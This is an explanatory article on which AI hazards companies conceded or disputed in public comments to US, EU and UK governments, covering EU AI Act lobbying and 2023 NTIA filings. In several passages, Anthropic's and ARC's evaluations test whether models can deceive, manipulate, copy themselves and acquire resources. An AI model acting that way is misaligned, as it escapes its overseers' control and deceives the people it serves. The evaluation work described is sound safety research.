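# Which AI Risks Companies Concede and Which They Contest in Public Comments

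## What a public comment is and how to read one for admissions of risk

A public comment is a written statement that a person or organization sends to a government about a rule, bill or policy question it is considering. Since 2020, the US, EU, UK and California governments have repeatedly asked for comments on artificial intelligence, and AI companies have responded, directly or through trade associations. Most of the responses carry a name and a date, and anyone can read them. They show which dangers a company was willing to acknowledge to a government that might legislate on them, and what the company asked for at the same time.

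A submission is any document of this kind. A hazard is a specific way AI could cause harm, such as by helping with biological weapons or discriminating in hiring. A company concedes a hazard when it says the hazard is real, or plausible enough to justify some action. It contests a hazard when it disputes that the hazard exists, that AI adds to it, that the evidence is sufficient, or that the hazard justifies the proposed duty. A company can do both in the same paragraph, by accepting that a hazard is real while opposing the law meant to address it.

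A few more terms describe whom and what a rule covers. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or decision. A bank that screens loan applicants with a model it bought is a deployer, while a company that trains a chatbot and also runs it is both. A general-purpose model can serve many tasks and fit into many products, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. These distinctions matter in the filings because a duty on frontier developers applies to a handful of firms, while a duty on deployers could apply to any employer with a résumé-screening tool.

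### Kinds of submission and their legal weight

Comments on a proposed federal rule in the United States have the strongest legal basis. Congress often leaves the details of a statute to an agency, which must then follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and typically allows at least 30 days for comment. It must review the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule, explains the rule's basis and purpose, and responds to the comments. A court can vacate the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored a required procedure.

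Judges largely created the duty to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) points out that section 553 of the Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to respond. For decades, courts treated an unanswered objection as a sign of poor reasoning. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and called responding a procedural duty, though only for "significant" comments.

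An agency does not have to do what commenters ask. Yackee (2019) writes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of the political science, that the public has a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence it. Interest groups often file comments anyway to put their views on the record in case they later challenge the rule in court. This probably affects how comments are drafted, since it gives lawyers a reason to include every objection they can think of and to keep admissions short.

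The procedure also has large exemptions for guidance documents, contracts and matters of agency management, so the White House doesn't have to follow it when telling agencies how to buy and use AI. Officials sometimes invite comments on such documents anyway, but section 553 doesn't require them to reply.

Many American filings on AI respond to a request for information or request for comment, in which an agency asks questions before it has proposed anything. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, issued one on AI accountability in 2023 and said it would rely on the answers in drafting a policy report (NTIA, 2023). Companies had no draft rule to oppose, so admitting a risk did them less harm than it would have in a comment on a proposed rule with penalties.

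British common law imposes no general obligation to consult, as the Court of Appeal restated in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). The obligation arises from a statute, from a legitimate expectation (such as one created by a promise or consistent past practice), or where failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A government under that obligation must meet four requirements named after *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. It must consult while proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and take the results "conscientiously" into account. The Court of Appeal held that a government survey of disabled people had not triggered these requirements, so a request for views does not create the duty by itself. Under the government's guidance, *Consultation Principles 2018*, departments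 should take responses into account and avoid asking questions on which they already have a final view.

European Union treaties require the European Commission to consult widely before it proposes legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend and adopt the text. A response to the Commission therefore comes early in the process, and companies often follow it with position papers aimed at the other two institutions.

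Letters on a bill carry the least legal weight of any public comment. Legislators don't have to read them, and a governor who signs or vetoes the bill doesn't have to explain the decision to the sender. But these letters tend to be blunt, because the sender is addressing a specific text and trying to influence a vote or signature.

Some submissions are not useful to an outside reader. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarizes over 60 responses to its draft, at least a quarter of them from industry, without attributing them individually. Outside readers can't connect a company to a position unless the company published its own response.

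### Whether comments change rules

Early studies of American rulemaking found few major changes between proposed and final rules. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Their influence grew as the business share of comments rose. Business supplied more than 57 percent of the comments in the sample and public interest groups 6 percent, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

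Other work that Yackee reviews found that, in a sample of 40 regulations from four agencies, final rules often included specific changes that interest groups had requested. But her study of 36 Department of Transportation rules found that businesses participated heavily and influenced some rules but did not dominate the process.

More recent research tracks the binding text itself and suggests that commenters are less powerful than they seemed. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two thirds of agency citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend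 in court while keeping their freedom to decide. The remaining third are not necessarily victories for commenters, because an agency may cite a comment and change the text for some other reason.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, using 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of other obligations. Within a single rulemaking, however, the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Opposition was no more effective than support. The agency revised 62.3 percent of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be chance.

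Proposed rules also change often before they become final, as Leahey found in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. A change that follows a company's request is therefore only weak evidence that the request caused it. The kind of request also matters. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that on prominent rules agencies made changes in response to more than half of the comments that merely sought clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a change of substance.

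These studies mostly concern fields such as pollution and transport, where agencies have long experience and settled statutes, so they apply imperfectly to AI. They still justify some caution about concluding that a company's filing changed a rule. If officials narrow a rule in the way a company wanted, the filing is good evidence of what the company wanted. Showing that it caused the change requires more evidence, such as an explanation from those officials or wording they took from the company.

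### A four-step scale

A reader can compare filings across countries and years by placing each one on a four-step scale, separately for each hazard. The invented sentences below all concern a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

| Step | Position in the submission | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hazard is absent | (The company discusses privacy and jobs only) |
| 2 | The company mentions the hazard and disputes it | "Textbooks already contain anything a model could tell an attacker." |
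| 3 | The company concedes the hazard and offers or supports voluntary measures only | "Models could help an attacker, and we test for this under our own policy." |
| 4 | The company concedes the hazard and accepts a binding duty | "The law should require developers to test for this before release." |

The example at step 2 is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, information and models allow. A company can make that argument and still regard biological weapons as a grave danger, because it is disputing only how much AI adds to that danger.

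A company can oppose a bill and still belong at step 4 if it proposes another enforceable duty for the same hazard. A company that concedes the hazard but says existing law is enough belongs at step 3, because it has accepted no new obligation. Some filings will fall between steps, and the reader then has to decide based on the wording of the passage.

Because two companies at the same step can want very different laws, a reader also needs to note any narrowing condition separately from the step. A narrowing condition is a limit attached to the concession that reduces which models, firms, uses or duties a rule covers. If the company at step 4 had written that the law should require testing "by developers of the most expensive models, provided that federal law replaces state law," it would still be at step 4. But the first condition would exempt most developers, and the second is a request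 for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption could remove stricter duties already in force.

### The Chamber of Commerce letter of August 2024

On August 22, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom to ask him to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Tom Quaadman, who headed the Chamber's technology center, signed the two-page letter, which includes the veto request twice.

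In the letter's second paragraph, the Chamber grants that regulators have "an important and appropriate role" in reducing the potential risks of AI, which looks like an admission. The next sentence calls the bill's requirements "premature" and objects that they would duplicate federal efforts. To show what regulation might cost, the Chamber cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, and its own finding that nearly a third of California's small businesses already use AI to raise their profitability. It warns that a patchwork of rules, together with requirements that might be impossible to meet, could hinder open-source models and deter the startups that rely on them. The Chamber closes by citing California Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had raised concerns about the bill's scope.

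The Chamber does not tie its sentence about government's role to any hazard, so the letter does not reach step 4, though that sentence might suggest it when read alone. The letter does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The Chamber also names no duty it would accept. The letter therefore belongs at step 1 for each of these hazards, with a note that the Chamber accepts regulation in general terms.

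The Chamber's objection that the requirements are "premature" is about timing, and the Chamber does not say what evidence or event would make them timely. Its duplication objection concerns which government should act. The Chamber does not dispute in either objection that a model could cause a catastrophe, so step 2 would be wrong as well. In its one passage on safety, the Chamber argues that access to model weights improves safety because outsiders can find and patch flaws. It quotes this from its own comment to NTIA earlier that year, which is a better starting point for its views on particular hazards.

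In its letter, the Chamber hints at conditions it might attach to a law it could support, such as federal action ahead of state action and lighter treatment for open-source models and small firms. It also opposes the bill only "as drafted," which leaves room for an amended version. But these are only hints, because the Chamber makes no specific concession that such conditions could narrow.

### Where the readings can mislead

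The Chamber's silence on biological weapons is weak evidence of what it thought about them, because a short letter asking for a veto is unlikely to survey dangers. Step 1 has the same problem with every comment. A company may omit a hazard because it thinks the danger is trivial, because its lawyers advised against raising it, or because nobody asked.

The last possibility is common, because governments choose the questions. In 2023, NTIA asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. A company that replied with eight pages on audits and none on weapons was answering the question. A hazard that a company raises unprompted is better evidence of its concerns than one it was asked about. The way governments ask also affects who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix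 of respondents varied with each government's outreach and the design of its consultation. In Australia, firms sent 106 responses, just under 24 percent of the total.

A trade association's comment may not reflect the views of each member. The association may take a harder line than some members would sign, which lets them benefit from the position without defending it. It may also say only what every member can accept, which would likely produce vague phrases about "potential risks". Tran and colleagues also found that associations cite legal and government material more often than individual firms do. It is safer to attribute an association's position to the association alone, and to look for members' own filings before drawing conclusions about them.

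Private lobbying is the largest gap in the public file, and closer reading cannot fill it. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA proceedings on toxic substances, in which regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Yackee found signs that off-the-record conversations before a proposal appears can keep unwanted items off the agenda. A company that persuades officials to drop a duty at that stage will have no reason to mention it in a comment, because the published draft will not contain it.

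## The EU AI Act, 2020 to 2023: harmful uses accepted, duties on general-purpose models resisted

The European Union began work on its AI law in February 2020, when the European Commission published a White Paper setting out policy options and invited comments until June 14. The Commission proposed to reserve most legal duties for "high-risk" applications. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) quotes its explanation that it would generally consider whether both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks, especially to safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights. Software that diagnoses hospital patients would probably count as high-risk, while software that schedules their appointments probably would not.

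This test suits a product with one purpose, but a model that can summarize contracts, write advertisements and rank job applicants has no single intended use. Companies spent much of the next three years arguing about who should be responsible for such a model.

In 2020, the main issue was still how many uses to regulate. Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* agreed that some uses need extra safeguards because of problems with safety, fairness and explainability, and named medicine and transportation as sensitive fields. But Google wanted existing review processes to cover AI. It proposed that companies assess themselves under official guidance where no existing regulation clearly applied, and it expected few such cases. Rappler reported that Google's 45-page filing also objected that the EU's definition of AI could cover all contemporary software.

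Microsoft was more willing to accept a new duty. In *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, Klynge (2020), writing for the company, said developers should disclose the limitations and risks of their systems, and that the law should require them to, at least for high-risk uses, if they did not do so voluntarily. He also asked the Commission to place each duty on whichever party could best comply with it. Both companies later used that principle to argue against duties on general-purpose models.

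### How worried the respondents were

The Commission's questionnaire asked for numerical answers, so researchers could compare hundreds of respondents. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) started with all 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of these, or about 40 percent.

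Respondents scored six concerns from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The study reports average scores, not the share of respondents who held each concern. The averages below are sums of the regression coefficients in its appendix.

| Concern about AI | Business | Academic | NGOs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May endanger safety | 4.02 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 4.61 |
| May breach fundamental rights | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.70 |
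| May lead to discriminatory outcomes | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| May take actions nobody can explain | 3.84 | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| May make it harder for victims to get compensation | 3.55 | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.42 |
| Is not always accurate | 3.57 | 4.15 | 4.29 | 4.46 |

Businesses scored every concern lower than the other groups did, but they still rated discrimination and rights violations as important. They differed least from academics on safety and most on unexplained actions, inaccuracy and compensation. One possible reason is that those three concerns directly involve the quality of a company's product and who pays when it fails.

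Respondents also scored six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and good training data. Businesses averaged 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academics, 4.72 for NGOs and 4.76 for the remaining group, which included trade unions and public authorities. Businesses rated clear liability and safety rules highest, at 4.36. Their reasons are unclear, because a company might want such rules to ensure that victims are compensated or to make its own liability predictable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a trade association, told the Commission that strict liability would discourage innovation.

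The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Tallberg and colleagues measured that strength on an index from 0 to 10. Using regression, they estimated the gap in concern at about 0.3 points at the bottom of the index and about 0.9 at the top. They had expected this, reasoning that firms in such countries have more to gain from a permissive market and that other groups there have seen more of AI's harms. The gap in support for legal requirements widens by a similar amount, but the evidence for this is weaker because the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

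The study provides less evidence about AI developers, because only 52 of the 201 businesses worked in technology. Tallberg and colleagues write that the technology firms were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but the corresponding row in their appendix has the opposite sign, and the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level. The Commission also chose the six concerns, and none specifically mentioned weapons or loss of control.

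### The 2021 proposal and the harms companies accepted

The Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation. An annex listed the high-risk uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, hiring and student assessment. Systems for these uses had to meet requirements on training data, human oversight and accuracy. For chatbots, the draft required only disclosure that they were chatbots. Fortune (2023) noted that the draft did not deal with general-purpose systems.

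The draft placed most duties on the "provider," usually the developer. It called the organization that used the system the "user," though companies preferred the term "deployer." Feedback closed on August 6, 2021, with 304 responses, according to JD Supra.

IBM (2021) supported all of the proposed bans, including the one on manipulation, and said people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. This position is step 4 on the four-step scale, where a company concedes the hazard and accepts a binding duty. On discrimination in hiring, IBM accepted that human resources software could pose risks to fundamental rights, but it asked the Commission to divide the category so that only some applications would count as high-risk. It did not specify which ones.

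IBM also considered some of the technical requirements impossible to meet. The draft required training data to be "free of errors" and human overseers to "fully understand" a system's limits, and IBM pointed out that no developer can guarantee what a user will understand. It wanted the draft to drop regulators' power to demand source code and to allow more than 24 months before the rules applied.

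Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) acknowledged that, without appropriate controls, scanning CVs could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft also said that protections for people affected by police use of remote biometric identification could be stronger, a rare case of a company inviting tighter rules.

Google took a harder line on compensation. In *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, its response to the Commission's consultation on liability for software and AI, Google argued that existing law was still fit for purpose and that the Commission's evaluation had identified only "hypothetical" challenges. This is step 2, since Google disputed the evidence of a problem. It also fits the questionnaire results, in which businesses ranked compensation as the least important of the six concerns.

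Meta supported Open Loop, a program that tested parts of the draft Act with Estonian and Maltese government bodies in June and July 2022 and produced recommendations for improving it. Because these came from a joint exercise, they are weak evidence of which harms Meta itself accepted.

### The argument for putting duties on the deployer

Microsoft argued that the risk comes from how software is used, and gave the example of a restaurant with a text analytics service. Using the service to find praise in customer reviews carries little risk, but using the same service to search CVs for keywords when shortlisting job applicants could affect people's rights.

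Customers choose how to use AI services, and Microsoft said suppliers often cannot see how customers build these services into their own systems. Many of the draft's duties depend on that knowledge. A supplier cannot arrange human oversight of hiring decisions, or monitor their effects on applicants, if it does not know its service is being used for hiring. In an October 2022 paper to EU officials, the US government similarly warned that risk-management duties would in some cases be impossible for general-purpose suppliers to meet. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces part of that paper.

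In August 2021, BSA, a software trade association whose members included IBM and Microsoft, started from the White Paper's principle that duties should fall on the party best placed to address a risk. It asked that the law treat a deployer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose as the "provider", instead of the original developer. Otherwise, BSA argued, the developer would have to either meet every requirement regardless of how customers used its system, or forbid them by contract from using it in any regulated field.

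The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) also argued that the user who adapts the tool should be responsible for compliance. A joint industry letter on the website of ZPP (2021), a Polish business association, gave the example of an open deepfake detector that a police force later adopts. The detector's developer might lack both the knowledge and the means to comply.

IBM and BSA proposed nearly identical clauses that would exclude suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data from the definition of a provider. Some of the wording came from a recital, an explanatory passage in the draft Act, but IBM was also a BSA member. Counting their filings as independent support would therefore overstate the backing for this exclusion.

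The argument has merit. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends partly on the employer's criteria, its applicant pool and whether a person reviews the rankings. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download may never learn that the employer is using it. Microsoft also accepted that suppliers have some responsibilities, saying they should test their systems, be transparent about them and adopt governance procedures.

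### The objection that deployers cannot fix the model

Suppose the restaurant's text service ranks women's CVs lower because of patterns in its training data. The restaurant might discover this by testing the service, and could then add human review or stop using it. But it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a law that made the restaurant responsible for the quality of that data would give the duty to a business that had never seen it.

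The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, criticized the industry position. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organization, that excluding general-purpose systems from the act would leave users with the entire burden of compliance. The institute later argued, in comments on the final negotiations, that the builders of these systems should carry most of the responsibility because they have the resources and knowledge to comply (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

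Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, likewise warned that the proposals risked shifting the burden to small firms that adapt these systems. It pointed out that the definitions under discussion would cover widely used cloud services, such as object detection from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as models like GPT-3.

The objection applies more to some products than to others. IBM described many of its products as tools that customers use to train systems on their own data, and those customers do control the data. But a customer that buys access to a finished language model controls very little of what went into it. The clause that IBM and BSA proposed would still have exempted suppliers of both kinds of product.

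The two sides also had different duties in mind. A deployer can decide whether a person checks each rejection, and a developer can measure whether its model treats similar CVs differently. A law can require both, but the 2021 draft put most duties on a single provider, so the two sides argued over who that provider was.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The Council of member governments reopened the question in 2022. In May its French presidency circulated text that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In September OpenAI sent the Commission and Council a seven-page *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The public learned of it in June 2023, when TIME reported on documents it had obtained through freedom of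 information requests.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its language model, was not a high-risk system "by itself" but that customers could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. The Council's draft exempted a general-purpose provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think that someone might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that a company would lose the exemption by studying misuse, which would reward companies for remaining ignorant of it.

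OpenAI suggested exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it. Its criticism of the existing wording was sound, and the change would have removed the incentive for providers to avoid looking for misuse. But the proposal included no outside check on the quality of their assessments.

OpenAI accepted a binding duty on deepfakes and disinformation, but asked for a lighter one than a European Parliament draft proposed. The draft would have classified many text and image generators as high-risk. OpenAI wanted to rely instead on the Act's disclosure article, which it said could require safeguards such as watermarks.

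It was more specific than IBM about hiring. It agreed that systems that make employment decisions, or serve as a primary input to them, should count as high-risk, and it said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. It wanted the high-risk category to exclude help with writing job descriptions and, in education, test questions. It also asked that safety updates not trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

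OpenAI's account of how it offered GPT-3 weakens the industry's claim that suppliers cannot see what customers do. Customers used the model through an application programming interface, so they sent requests to OpenAI's servers and never had a copy of it. The company said this allowed it to review signups and to identify and stop repeated abuse. A supplier that works this way can see much more than one that releases its model's weights, so a blanket exemption for lack of visibility would have covered companies that had chosen to monitor their customers.

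The paper does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its introduction describes OpenAI's goal of building artificial general intelligence, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says that governing such systems requires more than industry. The paper is therefore at step 1 on catastrophic hazards, although the drafts it addressed were mostly about uses such as hiring and education.

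Several of OpenAI's proposed amendments later appeared in the text that Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, according to a TIME report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That text did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It set a more limited group of requirements for powerful "foundation models," a separate category that OpenAI had encouraged, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but the US government and several trade associations had also opposed broad duties on general-purpose providers, so the documents don't show how much of the outcome was due to OpenAI.

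### From ChatGPT to the final Act

In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* of December 14, 2022, the German digital industry association Bitkom opposed any inclusion of general-purpose AI in the Act, saying it would undermine the risk-based approach. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), and leaving general-purpose models out became much harder to defend.

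By October 2023 negotiators were considering extra duties for the most capable and most widely used models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) still asked them to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a voluntary code for the most advanced models. Google said nobody had identified a specific risk from general-purpose AI. The paper also said that harmful capabilities drive risk and that very capable models could have new capabilities that present new risks. This is hard to reconcile with leaving responsibility to deployers, because the developer is best placed to test what a model can do before anyone uses it.

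Google also rejected using the amount of training computation to measure risk. It argued that two models could use the same amount even if only one had been carefully tested for safety. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but acknowledged that such tests were not yet well established. Waiting for them would have delayed any binding duty.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). Companies got some of their requests in full and others in part.

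| Request | Text of the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Make a deployer the provider if it turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use | Accepted in Article 25 |
| Exempt developers of general-purpose models from providers' duties | Rejected; Articles 53 and 55 create separate duties for them |
| Do not treat text and image generators as high-risk in themselves | Accepted; Article 50 imposes disclosure and marking duties |
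| Narrow the hiring category | Partly accepted; Article 6 exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Drop the demand for error-free data | Softened to "to the best extent possible" |
| Remove regulators' access to source code | Rejected, but regulators must first exhaust other checks or find them insufficient |
| Do not use training computation as a threshold | Rejected; more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |

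Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A later code of practice sets out how they can comply.

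The Act therefore only partly answers the objection about the restaurant. It makes the restaurant responsible for its CV screening, and the company that built the screening service on someone else's model is entitled to information about that model's capabilities and limits. But if the model falls below the systemic-risk level, Article 53 does not require the model's developer to correct a tendency to rank women lower.

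## US comments on audits and on government use of AI, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, while EU negotiators were still debating who should be responsible for general-purpose models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how outsiders could check AI systems. That November, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies operate, published a draft memo on how agencies should use AI. NTIA's questions concerned duties that AI companies might eventually have, while OMB's draft proposed duties for agencies, which would affect companies mainly through government contracts.

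### Who answered NTIA

NTIA (2023) asked 34 questions about audits, certifications, licensing and related methods, and received roughly 1,447 written comments by the June deadline. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Industry and its trade associations sent about 48 percent of the organizational comments, nonprofit advocates 37 percent, and academic and other research bodies 15 percent.

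The organizations conceded privacy risks most readily. More than 90 percent called data protection important to trustworthy AI. That is little evidence of which legal duties each would accept, and the largest developers differed on this question.

### Hazards and duties in the developers' filings

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) shows the sharpest change from earlier filings. Nine months before, the company had written to EU officials without mentioning any catastrophic hazard. In the NTIA comment, it wrote that future models might have capabilities dangerous enough to "pose significant risks to public safety." It expected the risks to grow with capability, particularly if a malicious actor directed the model or if the model was not properly aligned with human values. The second case is close to loss of control. However, OpenAI named no type of weapon or attack,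 and the automated tests it said it already used covered subjects such as erotic content, hateful content and self-harm.

OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models." It suggested that a developer might need a license to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt advanced security measures. Companies that supply computing power might also need licenses. OpenAI compared this to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

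This is step 4 on the four-step scale for risks to public safety. The word "future" narrows the idea, which, as OpenAI described it, would not cover the models the company was already selling. OpenAI also said that most of the details "could" be required, and that many questions about the design remained open.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) was longer and much more specific. The company proposed testing whether a model could deceive or manipulate people, upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks. It said frontier models could introduce unforeseen risks serious enough to be national security concerns. It also listed bias and unfairness as a problem AI adds to those of ordinary software.

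Anthropic asked the government to require external red teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave, before developers release advanced systems. It also proposed a confidential registry of large training runs. Before training began, a developer would tell its home government the model's type and size, the computing power, the expected completion date, the safety plan, the procedures for halting the run and the names of responsible staff.

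Anthropic suggested a cutoff of 10^26 computing operations, ten times the figure the EU later adopted for its presumption of systemic risk. In the same filing, it argued against regulating by computing power because such thresholds date quickly and a model's danger comes from its capabilities. It resolved this by proposing the cutoff only until better capability tests existed. Google also criticized compute thresholds that autumn, but wanted voluntary measures in the meantime.

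Anthropic's strictest proposal would have required a developer to halt deployment and notify regulators if a model crossed an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. There was no agreed threshold yet, and Anthropic wanted the government to fund research to find one. It also wanted good external red teaming to be available before the law required it, because most people with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. These conditions are reasonable, since a law cannot usefully require a test that nobody can run. But they had no deadline, so slow research could have delayed the requirement indefinitely.

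Microsoft also recommended licensing requirements for foundation models and infrastructure providers, along with a registry of high-risk systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published in May, had already proposed a licensing system under which licensees would give advance notice of large training runs, assess dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test a model before release. In July, Microsoft (2023) repeated its support for licensing in a list of voluntary commitments and promised to keep its high-risk models "within human control." Like OpenAI, it limited its licensing commitment to "highly capable" models.

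Google opposed a central regulator and wanted what it called a hub-and-spoke approach, in which a technical standards agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise each industry's existing regulators. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's argument that AI would raise different issues in financial services, health care and other regulated fields. According to Search Engine Journal, Google agreed that audits and certifications could provide assurance but said it was difficult to evaluate everything that affects a system's risk. It accepted risk-based rules for high-risk AI.

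| Company | Hazards in its 2023 position | Outside testing | Licensing or registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risks to public safety from misuse or misaligned models | Increasingly valuable, but an open question | Both, for the most capable future models |
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception, manipulation, bias | Mandatory before release, once good options exist | Confidential registration of runs from about 10^26 operations |
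| Microsoft | Dangerous capabilities, loss of human control | Included in its licensing proposal | Licensing for highly capable models; registry of high-risk systems |
| Google | Fairness, safety and privacy, in general terms | Useful, but hard to carry out | Preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI" |

The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft both called for a new national agency to issue licenses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed such an agency to Congress in May. But the company requested less in its filing than the news coverage suggests, because it asked for licensing without saying who should run it.

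### Why companies disagreed about outside audits

Anthropic had been working with an outside evaluator, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), since November 2022 to find out whether its model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources.

An auditor with ordinary customer access can miss a lot, because a model may perform a new task only after fine-tuning (further training on examples of that task). A criminal might fine-tune the model, so the auditor needs to do so too. The auditor could do this with a copy of the model's weights, but each extra copy raises the risk of theft. Anthropic was building an interface that would let ARC fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. It warned that some future evaluations, especially those that examine a model's inner workings, might still require access to them.

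Although ARC was an outside auditor, it relied heavily on Anthropic's staff, who knew best how to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested that companies and auditors exchange personnel. Exchanges would spread expertise but could leave auditors reviewing the work of recent colleagues.

Anthropic wrote that drawing out a model's capabilities should, at least in the near term, be joint research between auditors and companies "rather than a compliance exercise." This is hard to reconcile with requiring red teaming before release. Anthropic most plausibly meant that the research should come first and the mandate later.

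Trade associations were more skeptical. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA based on the docket, cites BSA, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) for the view that internal assessments were further developed than external ones. TechNet called it premature to require independent audits. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a "voluntary, risk-based" framework and complained that the scope of NTIA's questions was enormous.

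The Chamber estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, answered that audits cost little compared with developing a system. Both could be right, since a frontier developer could easily afford such an audit, while a small company that had bought a résumé-screening tool might stop using it. The estimate is therefore a better argument for limiting who needs an audit than for requiring none.

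BSA took an intermediate position. It supported requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to conduct impact assessments, in which a company works out in advance whom its system could harm and how. IBM wanted everyone who deploys AI to make an initial assessment and to keep detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses. Both would have accepted a binding duty but left companies to assess themselves.

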